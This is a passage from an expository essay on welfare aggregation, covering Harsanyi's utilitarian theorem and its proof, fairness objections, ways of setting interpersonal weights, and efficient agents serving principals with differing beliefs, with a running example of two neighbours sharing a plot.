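Nash bargaining isn't linear, since planning ahead gives the neighbours (5, 5) and waiting gives them (3.75, 5). Neither objects to planning ahead here, but in other cases they would disagree. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two problems they face. In one, Ada can have up to 10 while Ben has up to 2, and in the other, their utilities can sum to at most 10. Nash bargaining selects (10, 2) and (5, 5), so if they wait, Ada expects 7.5 and Ben expects 3.5. If they bargain in advance, they agree on (10, 2) in the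 first problem and (1, 9) in the second, and each expects 5.5. Ada therefore prefers to wait and Ben prefers to bargain in advance, even though both plans are efficient and both maximize the sum of utilities with equal weights.

Myerson also studied rules under which nobody expects less from planning ahead than from waiting, a condition he called concavity. He showed that such a rule is either utilitarian or egalitarian if it satisfies a weak Pareto condition and its choice doesn't change when options it didn't choose are removed (restated in Prettenthaler 2008, *Catastrophic Risk and Egalitarian Principles for Risk Transfer Mechanisms*). Under an egalitarian rule, deciding before the toss can give a different result from deciding after it, but everyone agrees that it is better to decide before.

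This is a stronger property than keeping to one's plans. In Prettenthaler's numerical example, a society of two people faces a disaster with a probability of 5%. Under its better prevention programme, their utilities are 500 and 1,000 if there is no disaster, and 1,000 and 400 if there is one. In either case, transfers could give them 500 each. A planner who maximises the smaller expected utility decides against transfers, because the expected utilities without them are 525 and 970. After a disaster, the same planner would want transfers, since 500 is more than 400. The planner can avoid this reversal by averaging the smaller of the two final utilities from the start, which gives 500 with transfers after a disaster and 495 without. So an egalitarian can be consistent over time, but weighted sums are distinctive in giving the same answer under both ways of evaluating a plan.

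### Harsanyi's premises

Harsanyi started from a group's preferences instead of a rule for choosing from feasible sets. His theorem has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. The group's preferences over lotteries satisfy them too.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. This is *Pareto indifference*.

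If all three hold, the group's utility function $g$ is a weighted sum of the individual ones plus a constant:

$$g = c + w_1u_1 + \dots + w_nu_n.$$

The group could be a family, a country or an AI acting for several people. The same weights apply to every choice among lotteries. However, the theorem requires everyone to use the same probabilities, and Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out that it doesn't extend well to people whose probabilities differ.

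The four plans for the neighbours' plot show how strong the premises are. One lottery gives a 50% chance each of the split and the walled garden. Another gives a 3/14 chance of the workshop and an 11/14 chance of the open garden. Both lotteries give Ada an expected utility of 4.5 and Ben an expected utility of 7.5, so the group has to be indifferent between them.

Suppose the group's utility for each plan is the product of the neighbours' utilities, which is 20 for the workshop, 48 for the split, 27 for the garden and 9 for the walled garden. The lottery with the split and the walled garden has an expected value of 28.5, and the other has 25.5. The group would strictly prefer the first lottery even though both neighbours are indifferent. To satisfy Pareto indifference, the group's utilities for the four plans must give the two lotteries equal expected values, and every set of four utilities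 that does so is a weighted sum of Ada's and Ben's utilities plus a constant.

### The proof

In *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, Hänni (2023) proves the theorem for any finite number of outcomes by looking for something that matters to the group but to none of its members. We number the outcomes from 1 to $m$ and write person $i$'s utility function as a list $u_i$ of $m$ numbers, and the group's as a list $g$. Let $\mathbf{1}$ be a list of $m$ ones. A lottery is a list of $m$ probabilities. Its expected utility for person $i$ is its dot product with $u_i$, where we multiply matching entries and add the results.

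We can always split the group's list into two parts, $g = s + d$, where $s$ is the projection of $g$ onto the space of combinations of $\mathbf{1}$ and the lists $u_i$. The other part, $d$, is at right angles to $\mathbf{1}$ and to every $u_i$, so its dot product with each of them is zero. We need to show that $d$ is zero.

Let $\mu$ be the lottery that gives every outcome a probability of $1/m$, and shift it slightly in the direction of $d$:

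$$\nu = \mu + \varepsilon d.$$

Since $d \cdot \mathbf{1} = 0$, the entries of $d$ sum to zero, so the probabilities in $\nu$ still sum to 1. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, none of them is negative, and $\nu$ is a lottery. For every person,

$$u_i \cdot \nu = u_i \cdot \mu + \varepsilon\, u_i \cdot d = u_i \cdot \mu.$$

Everyone is therefore indifferent between $\mu$ and $\nu$. By Pareto indifference the group is too, so $g \cdot d = 0$. But $g \cdot d = s \cdot d + d \cdot d = d \cdot d$, and this sum of the squares of the entries of $d$ is zero only if every entry is zero. So $g = s$, and the group's utility function is a weighted sum plus a constant.

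With the neighbours' four plans in the order workshop, split, open garden and walled garden, every direction at right angles to both neighbours' utilities and to the list of ones is a multiple of (3, –7, 11, –7). Moving probability in this direction turns the lottery between the split and the walled garden into the lottery between the workshop and the open garden.

### What each Pareto condition adds

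Pareto indifference doesn't make the weights positive. A group whose utility is minus the sum of everyone's utilities satisfies it, since such a group is indifferent whenever all its members are, but it opposes whatever they all want. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, lists what stronger conditions add:

| Condition on the group's preferences | Weights |
|---|---|
| Indifferent whenever everyone is indifferent | Any sign |
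| Finds a lottery at least as good whenever everyone does | Nonnegative |
| In addition, strictly prefers it if at least one person does | Positive |

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) write in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that Harsanyi used the indifference condition in his 1955 paper and suggested a strong version in a footnote.

To show that the weights can be nonnegative, Hänni considers every list of utilities that equals a constant plus a sum of the individuals' utilities with nonnegative weights. These lists form a closed convex cone. If $g$ lay outside the cone, a flat boundary would separate it from the cone, and a small change in probabilities perpendicular to that boundary would lower the group's expected utility without lowering any individual's. That would violate the condition in the middle row of the table.

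In the example of the neighbours' four plans, the strongest condition rules out giving Ada a weight of zero, because the group would then be indifferent to the wall.

The weights are unique only if nobody's utility function is a constant plus a weighted sum of the others'. Suppose Cleo's utility is always Ada's plus Ben's. Giving each person a weight of 1 produces a total of twice Ada's utility plus twice Ben's. Weights of 3 for Ada, 3 for Ben and –1 for Cleo produce the same total. The negative weight doesn't mean that the group opposes Cleo, because the group's preferences are the same with either set of weights.

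Harsanyi's theorem also takes everyone's preferences as given. If Ada changed her mind about gardens, the theorem would allow the group to use new weights. Amartya Sen objected that a real derivation of utilitarianism should fix the weights independently of the utility functions. Mongin answered with a version that covers every possible list of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions at once. He adds the condition that the group's ranking of two lotteries depends only on people's utilities for those two. The same weights then apply whatever people's preferences are, provided the set of lotteries has at least two dimensions (three outcomes are enough). But the weights now apply to the utility numbers as given, so somebody must first choose the unit for each person's utility.

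### When the Pareto condition nearly holds

If a group violates the Pareto condition only slightly, its utility is close to a weighted sum of its members' utilities plus a constant. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* considers a group that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a weakened Pareto condition. If every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, the group's utility for the first may be lower than for the second by at most $\varepsilon$. This condition holds exactly when some weighted sum with nonnegative weights, plus a constant, is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the group's utility for every lottery. If the set of lotteries is compact and the utilities are continuous, the distance from the group's utility to the closest such sum is exactly half the largest violation.

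For example, the group that multiplies the neighbours' utilities has a largest violation of 3, the difference between 28.5 and 25.5. The closest weighted sum is 10.5 times Ada's utility plus 11.5 times Ben's, minus 106.5. It gives the four plans 21.5, 46.5, 28.5 and 7.5, each of which differs from the product by 1.5. Since the products range from 9 to 48, this group is nearly utilitarian.

The size of $\varepsilon$ is meaningful only relative to the group's own scale. If $\varepsilon$ is as large as the difference between the group's best and worst outcomes, every group satisfies the condition. Strictly positive weights require a stronger condition, modelled on Geoffrion's definition of proper optima. The result relaxes only the Pareto premise, so it doesn't apply to a group that rejects the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

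### Objections from fairness

Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a society has good reason to reject one of those axioms, independence. Suppose again that there is only enough water for one vegetable bed, and that the group is indifferent between giving it all to Ada and giving it all to Ben. Independence requires the group to stay indifferent when both options are mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. Mixing each half and half with giving the water to Ada turns the first into Ada getting the water for certain, and the second into a fair coin toss between Ada and Ben. The group must therefore be indifferent between these two as well, but Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a chance.

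A utilitarian could use the toss only as a tie-breaker. If Ben's utility from the water were 9.9 instead of 10, giving it to Ada would total 10 and the toss would average only 9.95. Maximizing the sum would then rule out the toss, even though Ben's claim to a chance hardly seems weaker.

We can also count "Ada gets the water after a fair toss" and "Ada gets the water without one" as different outcomes. If Ben resents being passed over without a toss, his utilities should reflect this, and the sum may favour the toss. If the toss is fairer regardless of how anyone feels about it, the group's utility must include something that no member's utility does. The group then satisfies independence but violates Pareto indifference. So redescribing the outcomes reconciles a preference for the toss with the weighted sum only if people care about the procedure.

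Pareto indifference also faces an objection, which is clearest in the step that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use to explain the theorem without linear algebra. In one lottery, Ada and Ben either both get a good crop or both get nothing, with equal chances. In a second lottery, exactly one of them gets a good crop, and each is equally likely to be the one. Each neighbour has a 50% chance of a good crop in both lotteries and is therefore indifferent between them, so Pareto indifference requires the group to be indifferent too. But the second lottery is certain to leave them unequal, and someone who cares about equality in the final result will prefer the first.

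The premise we reject thus depends on which kind of fairness we want. If we apply a formula such as the product to people's expected utilities, as Nash bargaining does, we satisfy Pareto indifference but violate independence. If we instead apply it to their utilities in each outcome and then average the results, we satisfy independence but violate Pareto indifference.

Diamond's position doesn't have to be wasteful. The neighbours can use Nash bargaining to choose a single plan for all their future problems, and the plan will be efficient in expected utilities. They then have to stick to the result, as with the coin toss for the water. A group that binds itself this way isn't irrational, so independence for society looks like the weakest of Harsanyi's premises.

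### Whether the utilities measure well-being

Even if we accept all the premises, the theorem may not support utilitarianism. Sen complained that it yields "only linearity", not "utilitarianism as such". Classical utilitarians wanted to add up amounts of well-being, whereas von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe which gambles people would take.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the gap with a utility function equal to the square root of well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their utilities sum to about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other has none, the sum is about 3.2. Total well-being is the same in both outcomes, but the group prefers the equal one. This is prioritarianism, the view that a gain in well-being matters more if the person who receives it is worse off. On this reading of Harsanyi's theorem, the group should maximise total well-being if it is right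 to be neutral about risks to one's own well-being, and should give priority to the worse off if it is right to be cautious.

John Weymark added that the sum itself depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If we describe the same preferences with the exponential of each person's utility, the group ranks sure outcomes by the product of these new numbers, though its preferences haven't changed. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow us to use a scale on which the group's utility is a sum, but they don't show that this scale measures anything beyond those preferences.

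Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply by introducing a classical utilitarian observer, who ranks sure outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, $z_1 + \dots + z_n$. They assume that each person prefers sure outcomes that give them more well-being, but initially assume nothing about how people's attitudes to gambles relate to their well-being. Their crucial assumption is that the observer's ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and Pareto indifference.

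Harsanyi's theorem then applies to the observer, whose utility over lotteries must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. On sure outcomes it must also rise with total well-being, so it has the form $f(z_1 + \dots + z_n)$. If $f_i(z_i)$ is person $i$'s weighted utility, we have, leaving out a constant,

$$f(z_1 + \dots + z_n) = f_1(z_1) + \dots + f_n(z_n).$$

Suppose there are two people, Ada and Ben, and Ada's well-being rises by a fixed amount. The right side rises by an amount that doesn't depend on Ben's well-being, so the left side must rise by the same amount whatever the total was before. For continuous functions, this is possible only if $f$ is a straight line, and then each $f_i$ is a straight line with the same slope. People's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities therefore do measure their well-being, apart from the zero point and the unit. So any other observer who satisfies Harsanyi's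 premises must also maximise a weighted sum of well-being.

The argument requires that people's levels of well-being can vary independently enough of one another, and the basic version also requires the possible outcomes to form a connected set. These conditions are fairly mild, but the assumption about lotteries is more demanding. If Ada's utility is the square root of her well-being, she is indifferent between 2.5 units for certain and an equal chance of 10 or nothing. A utilitarian who maximises expected total well-being would prefer the gamble for her, since it averages 5 units, and would therefore violate Pareto indifference while satisfying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

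Fleurbaey and Mongin argue that Harsanyi couldn't consistently reject the assumption, because it only requires the utilitarian to meet a condition that Harsanyi set for every observer. This defends Harsanyi against Sen's objection. But a utilitarian who thinks Ada is too cautious about her own well-being can still reject the assumption and need not accept that her choices between gambles measure how well off she is. Fleurbaey and Mongin also concede that the weights in their result may be unequal, whereas classical utilitarians count everyone's well-being equally.

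## What the weights mean and how they could be set

Classical utilitarians want everyone to count equally, but equal weights alone don't guarantee this. A weight means nothing until we fix the unit of that person's utility, as we saw with the plans for the plot. In the later example, where Ada and Ben can draw lots among plans worth (0, 10), (6, 8), (9, 4) and (10, 0), tripling all of Ada's numbers changes which plan equal weights select.

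| Plan, in the original units | Total, equal weights | Total after tripling Ada's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 10 | 10 |
| (6, 8) | 14 | 26 |
| (9, 4) | 13 | 31 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 30 |

If positive weights select an outcome, we can multiply each person's utilities by that person's weight, and the outcome will have the highest unweighted total in the new units. Even a planner who gives Ada a million times Ben's weight can truthfully claim to maximise an unweighted total. So the match between efficient outcomes and weighted sums doesn't support any claim that people count equally.

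Weights work like exchange rates. In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) point out that a weighted sum makes sense only if everyone's utility is in the same unit or the weights convert it into a common unit. Otherwise, adding Ada's 6 to Ben's 8 is like adding 6 dollars to 8 yen. Setting the weights is therefore the same problem as comparing different people's utilities.

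### Equal ranges

The simplest rule rescales each person's utilities so that their worst outcome gets 0 and their best gets 1, then adds them up. In the example, both neighbours' utilities range from 0 to 10, so (6, 8) wins with 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, against 1.3 for (9, 4). Tripling Ada's numbers no longer changes the result, because it triples her range too.

In *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), Dhillon and Mertens derive this rule from weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's conditions for turning individual preferences into a group preference. Arrow proved that no rule meets all of his original conditions. One of them, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens argue that meaningful comparisons between people have to violate this condition, because we can tell how strongly someone prefers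 one option to another only by considering other options too. Their main change is to let the group's ranking depend on how strong people's preferences are.

The drawback is that an option nobody wants can change the result. Suppose someone proposes paving over the plot, which would be worth –30 to Ada and 0 to Ben. Ada's range grows from 10 to 40, so each of her units counts a quarter as much as one of Ben's. The plan worth (0, 10), which is Ada's worst of the original four, then beats (6, 8) by 1.75 to 1.70. *Fair Utilitarianism* describes the rule more loosely, with a "good" option at 1 and a "bad" one at 0, and these are usually but not always the best and the worst. Fixing two such reference options in advance would stop the paving proposal from affecting the result, but the neighbours would have to agree on them.

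Karni and Weymark derive the same rule from Harsanyi's premises plus one about impartiality. They measure how strongly Ada prefers one lottery to another by an equivalent change in her chance of getting her best outcome instead of her worst. If the better lottery is worth as much to her as raising that chance from 50% to 70%, the strength of her preference is 0.2. Their extra premise covers cases where two people disagree about a pair of lotteries and everyone else is indifferent. If the two preferences are equally strong, the group must be indifferent too. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group already maximises a weighted sum, so in such a case

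$$w_{\text{Ada}} \times 0.2 = w_{\text{Ben}} \times 0.2,$$

and the two weights are equal. Karni and Weymark also assume that for each person there is a pair of lotteries that matters to that person alone, which guarantees that every two people have a conflict of this kind.

The proof is valid, but the weights come out equal because of how Karni and Weymark measure strength. If we counted every change in Ada's chances double, the same premise would give her twice Ben's weight. Karni and Weymark call their scale a normative choice and acknowledge that it treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. Someone whom nothing affects very much therefore gets as much influence as someone whose life could go wonderfully or terribly. This seems to me the most serious objection to the rule.

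### Equal variances

A range depends only on the highest and lowest values. Suppose there are ten plans. Ada gets 10 from five of them and 0 from the other five, while Ben gets 10 from one, 0 from one and 5 from the other eight. Both ranges are 10, so the range rule gives their units equal weight. But most choices between two plans make no difference to Ben, while more than half make the largest possible difference to Ada, so she has more influence overall.

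Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, would instead scale utilities so that everyone's have the same variance, the average squared distance from the mean. This means dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance, which is 5 for Ada and about 2.24 for Ben. If the neighbours must choose between a plan worth (10, 5) and one worth (0, 10), the range rule selects the first by 15 to 10 in the original units, and the variance rule selects the second by 4.47 to 4.24.

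Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want a rule that gives everyone an equal say. They mostly discuss moral theories instead of people, because someone who is unsure which theory is right also has to find a common scale. In their example, Sophie has 99% confidence in a utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confidence in a theory that forbids all lying. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. Under the range rule, lying is as wrong on the second theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the first. Sophie would have to tell the truth even if she had only 0.000001% confidence in the second theory. That theory has so much influence because it sorts nearly all options into two groups, as Ada does with the ten plans.

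Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli had each mentioned an alternative to show that the range rule is arbitrary. Sen's in effect equalises the distance from the worst option to the mean, and Sepielli's the distance from the mean to the best. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both because these rules give different weights to people whose utilities are mirror images. Suppose nine plans out of ten give one person 10 and the last gives 0, while another person gets 0 from nine plans and 10 from the last. The best plan is 1 above the mean for the first person and 9 above it for the second, so Sepielli's rule would give the first person nine times the second's weight. The variance rule gives them equal weight. It also follows from each of two ways of making "equal say" precise, though Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call their conclusion tentative.

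All these rules can rank options in a cycle if we rescale separately for each decision. When there are only two options, everyone who isn't indifferent gets the same gap between them, so adding up the utilities amounts to a majority vote. Suppose Ada ranks three plans A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cleo ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to rescale over all the decisions that might come up, which also allows a decision to matter more to one person than to another. But this is much harder to apply, because we would need to know roughly where each option falls among all possible ones.

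It also requires a probability for each option, and these probabilities can change the result. If the four plans in the neighbours' first example are equally likely to come up, the standard deviations are 3.90 for Ada and 3.84 for Ben. Their weights are almost equal, and (6, 8) wins. If (0, 10) hardly ever comes up and the other three are equally likely, the standard deviations are about 1.70 and 3.27. Ada's weight is then 1.92 times Ben's, and (9, 4) wins. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take the probabilities from the decision-maker's prior, the credences that person holds before seeing any evidence. A group would have to agree on one prior, and the rule does not specify which.

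The post *Comparing Utilities* mentions a practical advantage of equal variances. Under the range rule, people can gain influence by reporting a 0 or a 1 for every option. This raises their variance, so the variance rule scales their numbers back down. But the post also passes on a warning from the voting theorist Jameson Quinn that the variance rule assumes everyone has the same beliefs about the outcome of an election.

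### Equal noticeable steps

In 1881 Francis Edgeworth suggested using the smallest improvement a person can notice as a unit, which doesn't depend on a list of options. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) defend his idea in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, but enough grains make a noticeable difference. We can in principle count how many noticeable steps separate two outcomes. Suppose Ada notices a change of half a unit of utility and Ben notices only a full unit. Then (9, 4) is worth 18 steps to Ada and 4 to Ben, and its total of 22 beats the total of 20 for (6, 8).

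Argenziano and Gilboa derive these weights from a condition they call consistency. If only Ada's goods change, society should prefer the change exactly when Ada noticeably prefers it. One step for Ada must then be just noticeable to society, and so must one step for Ben. The two steps therefore count equally, and each person's weight is the inverse of their smallest noticeable change.

The main worry is that people with finer perception count for more. In Argenziano and Gilboa's example, a wine expert and a layperson divide two bottles, one exquisite and one ordinary. The expert gets the better bottle because she notices many more steps between them, although she probably became an expert by drinking good wine. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that a model covering several periods could include the layperson's chance to learn, but leave that model to future research. It is also hard to believe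 that a barely noticeable improvement in someone's coffee matters as much as a barely noticeable easing of someone else's severe pain.

### Weights from a market

Another approach takes the weights from what people already have. In 1960 Takashi Negishi pointed out that a competitive market equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of utilities, in which each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of income, the utility they would get from one more unit of money. Suppose Ada has a wealth of 9, Ben has 1, and each has a utility equal to the logarithm of their wealth. Their marginal utilities are 1/9 and 1, so their weights are 9 and 1. To check this, we can divide the total of 10 so as to maximise

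$$9 \ln x + \ln(10 - x),$$

where $x$ is Ada's share. At the maximum $9/x = 1/(10-x)$, so $x = 9$, which is what she already has. Equal weights would give each of them 5. Argenziano and Gilboa describe the market's weights as "one dollar, one vote".

These weights can't justify the distribution they come from. If Ben had started with 9 and Ada with 1, the same method would have given Ben nine times Ada's weight, and that distribution would have maximized the weighted sum instead. Negishi mainly wanted a mathematical tool for proving that equilibria exist. Some climate economists use his weights because the best policy under equal weights would include an immediate transfer of wealth from rich regions to poor ones, whatever happens to the climate. Their choice is understandable if they want to study climate policy separately from redistribution, but it means that a dollar of damage counts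 the same everywhere, even though losing a dollar hurts poor people more.

Adding up gains and losses in money has a similar effect. Suppose a policy gives Ada 1 and takes 0.5 from Ben. The money total rises by 0.5, and with weights of 9 and 1 the weighted sum of log utilities also rises by about 0.25. With equal weights, the sum of log utilities falls by 0.59. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) write in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* that averages of such money measures have become the default in empirical studies of industry, trade and health care. They cite Matt Backus and colleagues, who argue that these averages imply weights that favour people with high incomes.

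Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey suggest looking at the median as well. If one person gains 10 and two others lose 1 each, the average change is positive but the median is negative. Ranking policies by the median doesn't require comparing utilities, but they prove that it violates Harsanyi's Pareto condition. Using the median therefore avoids the problem of setting weights, but it means giving up the weighted sum.

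### Weights from an agreement

Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, proposed finding the weights and the outcome together. An outcome is acceptable only if, under some weights, it is both efficient (it has the highest weighted total) and equitable. In the simplest case, where people either all agree or get nothing from cooperating, an outcome is equitable if everyone has the same weighted gain over having no agreement.

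If Ada and Ben would each have a utility of 0 without an agreement, only (6, 8) passes this test in the four-plan example. With a weight of 4 for Ada and 3 for Ben, (6, 8) gives each of them a weighted gain of 24, and no outcome has a weighted total above 48. The plan worth (9, 4) also totals 48, but its weighted gains are unequal, at 36 and 12.

This is also the Nash bargaining solution. Let $g_i$ be person $i$'s gain at an acceptable outcome. Since the weighted gains are equal, we can scale the weights so that $w_i = 1/g_i$. For any other feasible gains $v_i$, the total can't be higher, so with $n$ people

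$$\frac{v_1}{g_1} + \dots + \frac{v_n}{g_n} \le n.$$

The average of these ratios is at most 1. If the ratios are nonnegative, their product is therefore also at most 1, so no other outcome has a higher product of gains. The bound on the average also means that no outcome can give everyone a ratio above 1, so the acceptable outcome maximises the smallest weighted gain, as an egalitarian in the tradition of John Rawls might want. With Shapley's weights, the utilitarian and the egalitarian can thus accept the same outcome. Yaari (1981), in *Rawls, Edgeworth, Shapley, Nash*, re-examined these approaches together as theories of distributive justice.

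They agree only because the weights depend on what each person could get without a deal. If Ada could secure 6 on her own, the acceptable outcome would be (9, 4), where Ada gains 3, Ben gains 4, and both weighted gains are 12. She gets more because she needs Ben less. This plausibly describes negotiations, and Shapley calls comparisons of utility a derivative concept that plays a sometimes hidden role in theories of bargaining. It is much less convincing as an ethical standard, because it rewards people for being able to walk away.

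### Refusing to compare

All of these rules add something that people's preferences don't contain, which is why Robbins regarded any comparison between people as a value judgment. Someone who overrides Ben because the total is higher relies on an exchange rate they chose themselves. On the strictest version of this view, economists should recommend only Pareto improvements and leave everything else to politics.

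But someone still has to choose among the efficient outcomes. If a planner's choices satisfy Harsanyi's premises, they correspond to some set of weights, whether or not the planner believes in comparing people's welfare. The planner can avoid this only by rejecting a premise, for example by leaving many pairs of options unranked.

The philosopher John Broome goes further in *Weighing Goods* (1991), arguing that when we judge whose benefit counts for more, we also judge whose benefit is greater. Suppose a planner thinks it better to move from (9, 4) to (6, 8). According to Broome, the planner has judged that Ben gains more from the move than Ada loses, and didn't need to measure either amount first. This judgment doesn't depend on units either, since tripling Ada's numbers would only mean cutting her weight to a third.

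Broome's reply removes the need for a measuring instrument, but it doesn't help a planner who doesn't yet know which move is better. It also conflicts with prioritarianism. A prioritarian may think that Ben's benefit is smaller than Ada's loss but still counts for more, because Ben is worse off. If "counts for more" and "is greater" mean the same thing, this view contradicts itself. Yet it seems intelligible, which is a good reason to think that we have some idea of how large a benefit is before we decide how much it should count.

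### Rough comparisons

We may be able to compare people's well-being roughly, if not exactly. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) gives the example of Zara and her family, who are healthy, comfortable and safe, and Juan and his family, who are suffering in a concentration camp. Hardly anyone would deny that Zara is better off than Juan. If both families lived in similar conditions, it might be impossible to say who was happier, but many public decisions don't require such precision. Pivato's examples include disaster relief and quarantining a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague.

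He also points out that people compare different psychologies whenever they think about their own lives. Someone who says she was happier at university than at school is comparing two people with different tastes and beliefs, and so is someone deciding whether to undergo psychotherapy. If we can compare our past and possible future selves, we can plausibly make at least some comparisons with others.

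Pivato's model ranks combinations of a person's psychology and circumstances, but it leaves many pairs unranked. The ranking has to meet only two requirements. First, when it compares different circumstances for the same psychology, it must follow the preferences of a person with that psychology. Second, whatever circumstances one person is in, there must be some circumstances, possibly extreme, that would make a person with any other psychology at least as well off, and some that would make them no better off. Sen proposed a similar approach in 1970. Pivato concludes that even such weak assumptions can narrow the choice to a relatively small part of the Pareto frontier.

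The four-plan example shows how this can happen. Suppose we agree only that one of Ada's units matters between half and twice as much as one of Ben's. We then rank one outcome above another if it has a higher total at every exchange rate in this range. The plan worth (6, 8) beats (0, 10), because Ada's gain of 6 is worth at least 3 of Ben's units and he loses only 2. The plan worth (9, 4) beats (10, 0), because Ben gains 4 and Ada's loss is worth at most 2 of his units. The same comparisons rule out the lotteries on the two outer edges of the frontier. Only the edge from (6, 8) to (9, 4) remains, which is about a third of the frontier's length. If we also agreed that Ada's units matter at most 1.25 times as much as Ben's, only (6, 8) would remain.

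How much a rough comparison helps depends on the shape of the frontier. When we replaced the edge between (6, 8) and (9, 4) with a shallow arc, changing the weight ratio from about 1.27 to 1.41 moved the optimum from one end of the arc to the other. Even a fairly precise comparison could therefore leave every point on the arc as a possible optimum.

Pivato offers two interpretations of the pairs that remain unranked. There may be a true and complete ranking of how well off people are that we know only in part. In that case, better evidence about people's lives could narrow the frontier further. Or there may be no fact about who is better off in the close cases, in which case more evidence would not settle them.

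## Efficiency when people hold different beliefs

So far Ada and Ben have agreed on every probability, as Harsanyi's theorem requires. If they disagree, an efficient plan may have to change their weights as events unfold.

Suppose Ada and Ben will share a cake tomorrow, after they have seen the weather, and each person's utility is the share they get. Ada thinks the chance of rain is 0.9, and Ben thinks it is 0.1. An even split gives each a utility of 0.5. But they could agree today that Ada gets the whole cake if it rains and Ben gets it if it stays dry. Each would then have an expected utility of 0.9, because each is 90% sure of getting the cake. By their own beliefs, the even split is inefficient, even though neither cares about the weather for its own sake.

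Efficiency and weighted sums still partly match when people hold different beliefs. If we calculate each person's expected utility from that person's own beliefs, lotteries over plans still make the feasible set convex, so every efficient plan maximises a weighted sum of these expected utilities. But the differences in belief change how the plan treats people once the weather is known.

### Weights that follow the evidence

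Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, study an agent, such as a robot or a company, that acts for several people with different beliefs. Let $P_i(o)$ be the probability that person $i$ gives to an observation $o$, and let $E_i[u_i \mid o]$ be that person's expected utility once $o$ is known. The weighted sum is then

$$\sum_i w_i E_i[u_i] = \sum_o \sum_i w_i P_i(o)\, E_i[u_i \mid o].$$

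The agent can plan its response to each observation separately, so it reaches the highest total by maximising the inner sum for every $o$. Person $i$'s weight in that sum is $w_i P_i(o)$, so under an efficient plan the agent multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what the agent observes. If Ada and Ben start with equal weights, the ratio of her weight to his becomes 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1, when it rains, so Ada gets the cake, and 1 to 9 when it stays dry.

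The same rule applies to a sequence of observations. If both neighbours keep their probabilities and treat each day as independent, two rainy days move the ratio to 81 to 1, while one rainy day and one dry day leave it at 1 to 1. After ten rainy days in a row, Ada's weight is about 3.5 billion times Ben's. If they shared beliefs, each observation would multiply both weights by the same number, and the ratio would stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

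The calculation looks like Bayesian updating, the standard way to revise probabilities from evidence. Critch and Russell prove their theorem by imagining that a weighted coin picks one of the two people, whose beliefs about the world are then true and whose utilities then apply. The changing weights are the probabilities that the coin picked each person. The agent is settling a bet between the two people about how the world works, not learning whose preferences matter more.

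Critch and Russell describe the match as exact but allow weights of zero, so they overlook cases like the walled garden. The match is exact when all weights are strictly positive, because their decision problems are finite and the feasible set is therefore a polyhedron.

An agent with fixed weights could still carry out the bet in our example, because equal weights make every division of the cake a tie, which the agent could break according to the weather. Critch and Russell rule this out with an example in which half a cake is worth 20, a whole one 30 and none 0. Their two people disagree about the cake's colour, but we can keep the weather. The bet now gives each neighbour an expected 27, compared with 20 for the even split. Whatever the weather, an agent with fixed weights gives the whole cake to Ada or Ben if that person's weight is more than twice the other's, and splits it if neither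 weight is as much as twice the other. If one weight is exactly twice the other, the agent may either split the cake or give it all to the person with the larger weight, so the other person never gets more than half. Every fixed ratio therefore leaves at least one of them with less than 27.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of this work, describes two nations that must decide whether to share a powerful AI system. If they can't agree on a policy, they may build competing systems in a hurry. A policy that settles bets makes sharing more attractive, since each side expects to win. But as with the coin toss for the water, both sides have to keep to the agreement after one has lost.

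### One belief for the whole group

The agent that settles bets has no single probability of rain. We might prefer a group to have one, along with a single utility function, and to rank one plan above another whenever all its members do. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved that in general only a dictatorship meets these requirements.

Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives a simple version for two people. It assumes that both people and the group maximise expected utility, that the two people's beliefs differ, and that neither person's utility function is a constant plus a multiple, positive or negative, of the other's. If the group strictly prefers a plan whenever both people do, it must have the beliefs and utility function of one of them. If the group must also follow one person's preference when the other is indifferent, no such group exists, because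 even a dictatorship fails the second condition.

We can see why by looking at the weights. By the same reasoning as in Harsanyi's theorem, the group's expected utility must be a weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities plus a constant. Call the weights $a_1$ and $a_2$. When the weather is $s$, the ratio of Ada's influence to Ben's is

$$\frac{a_1 P_1(s)}{a_2 P_2(s)}.$$

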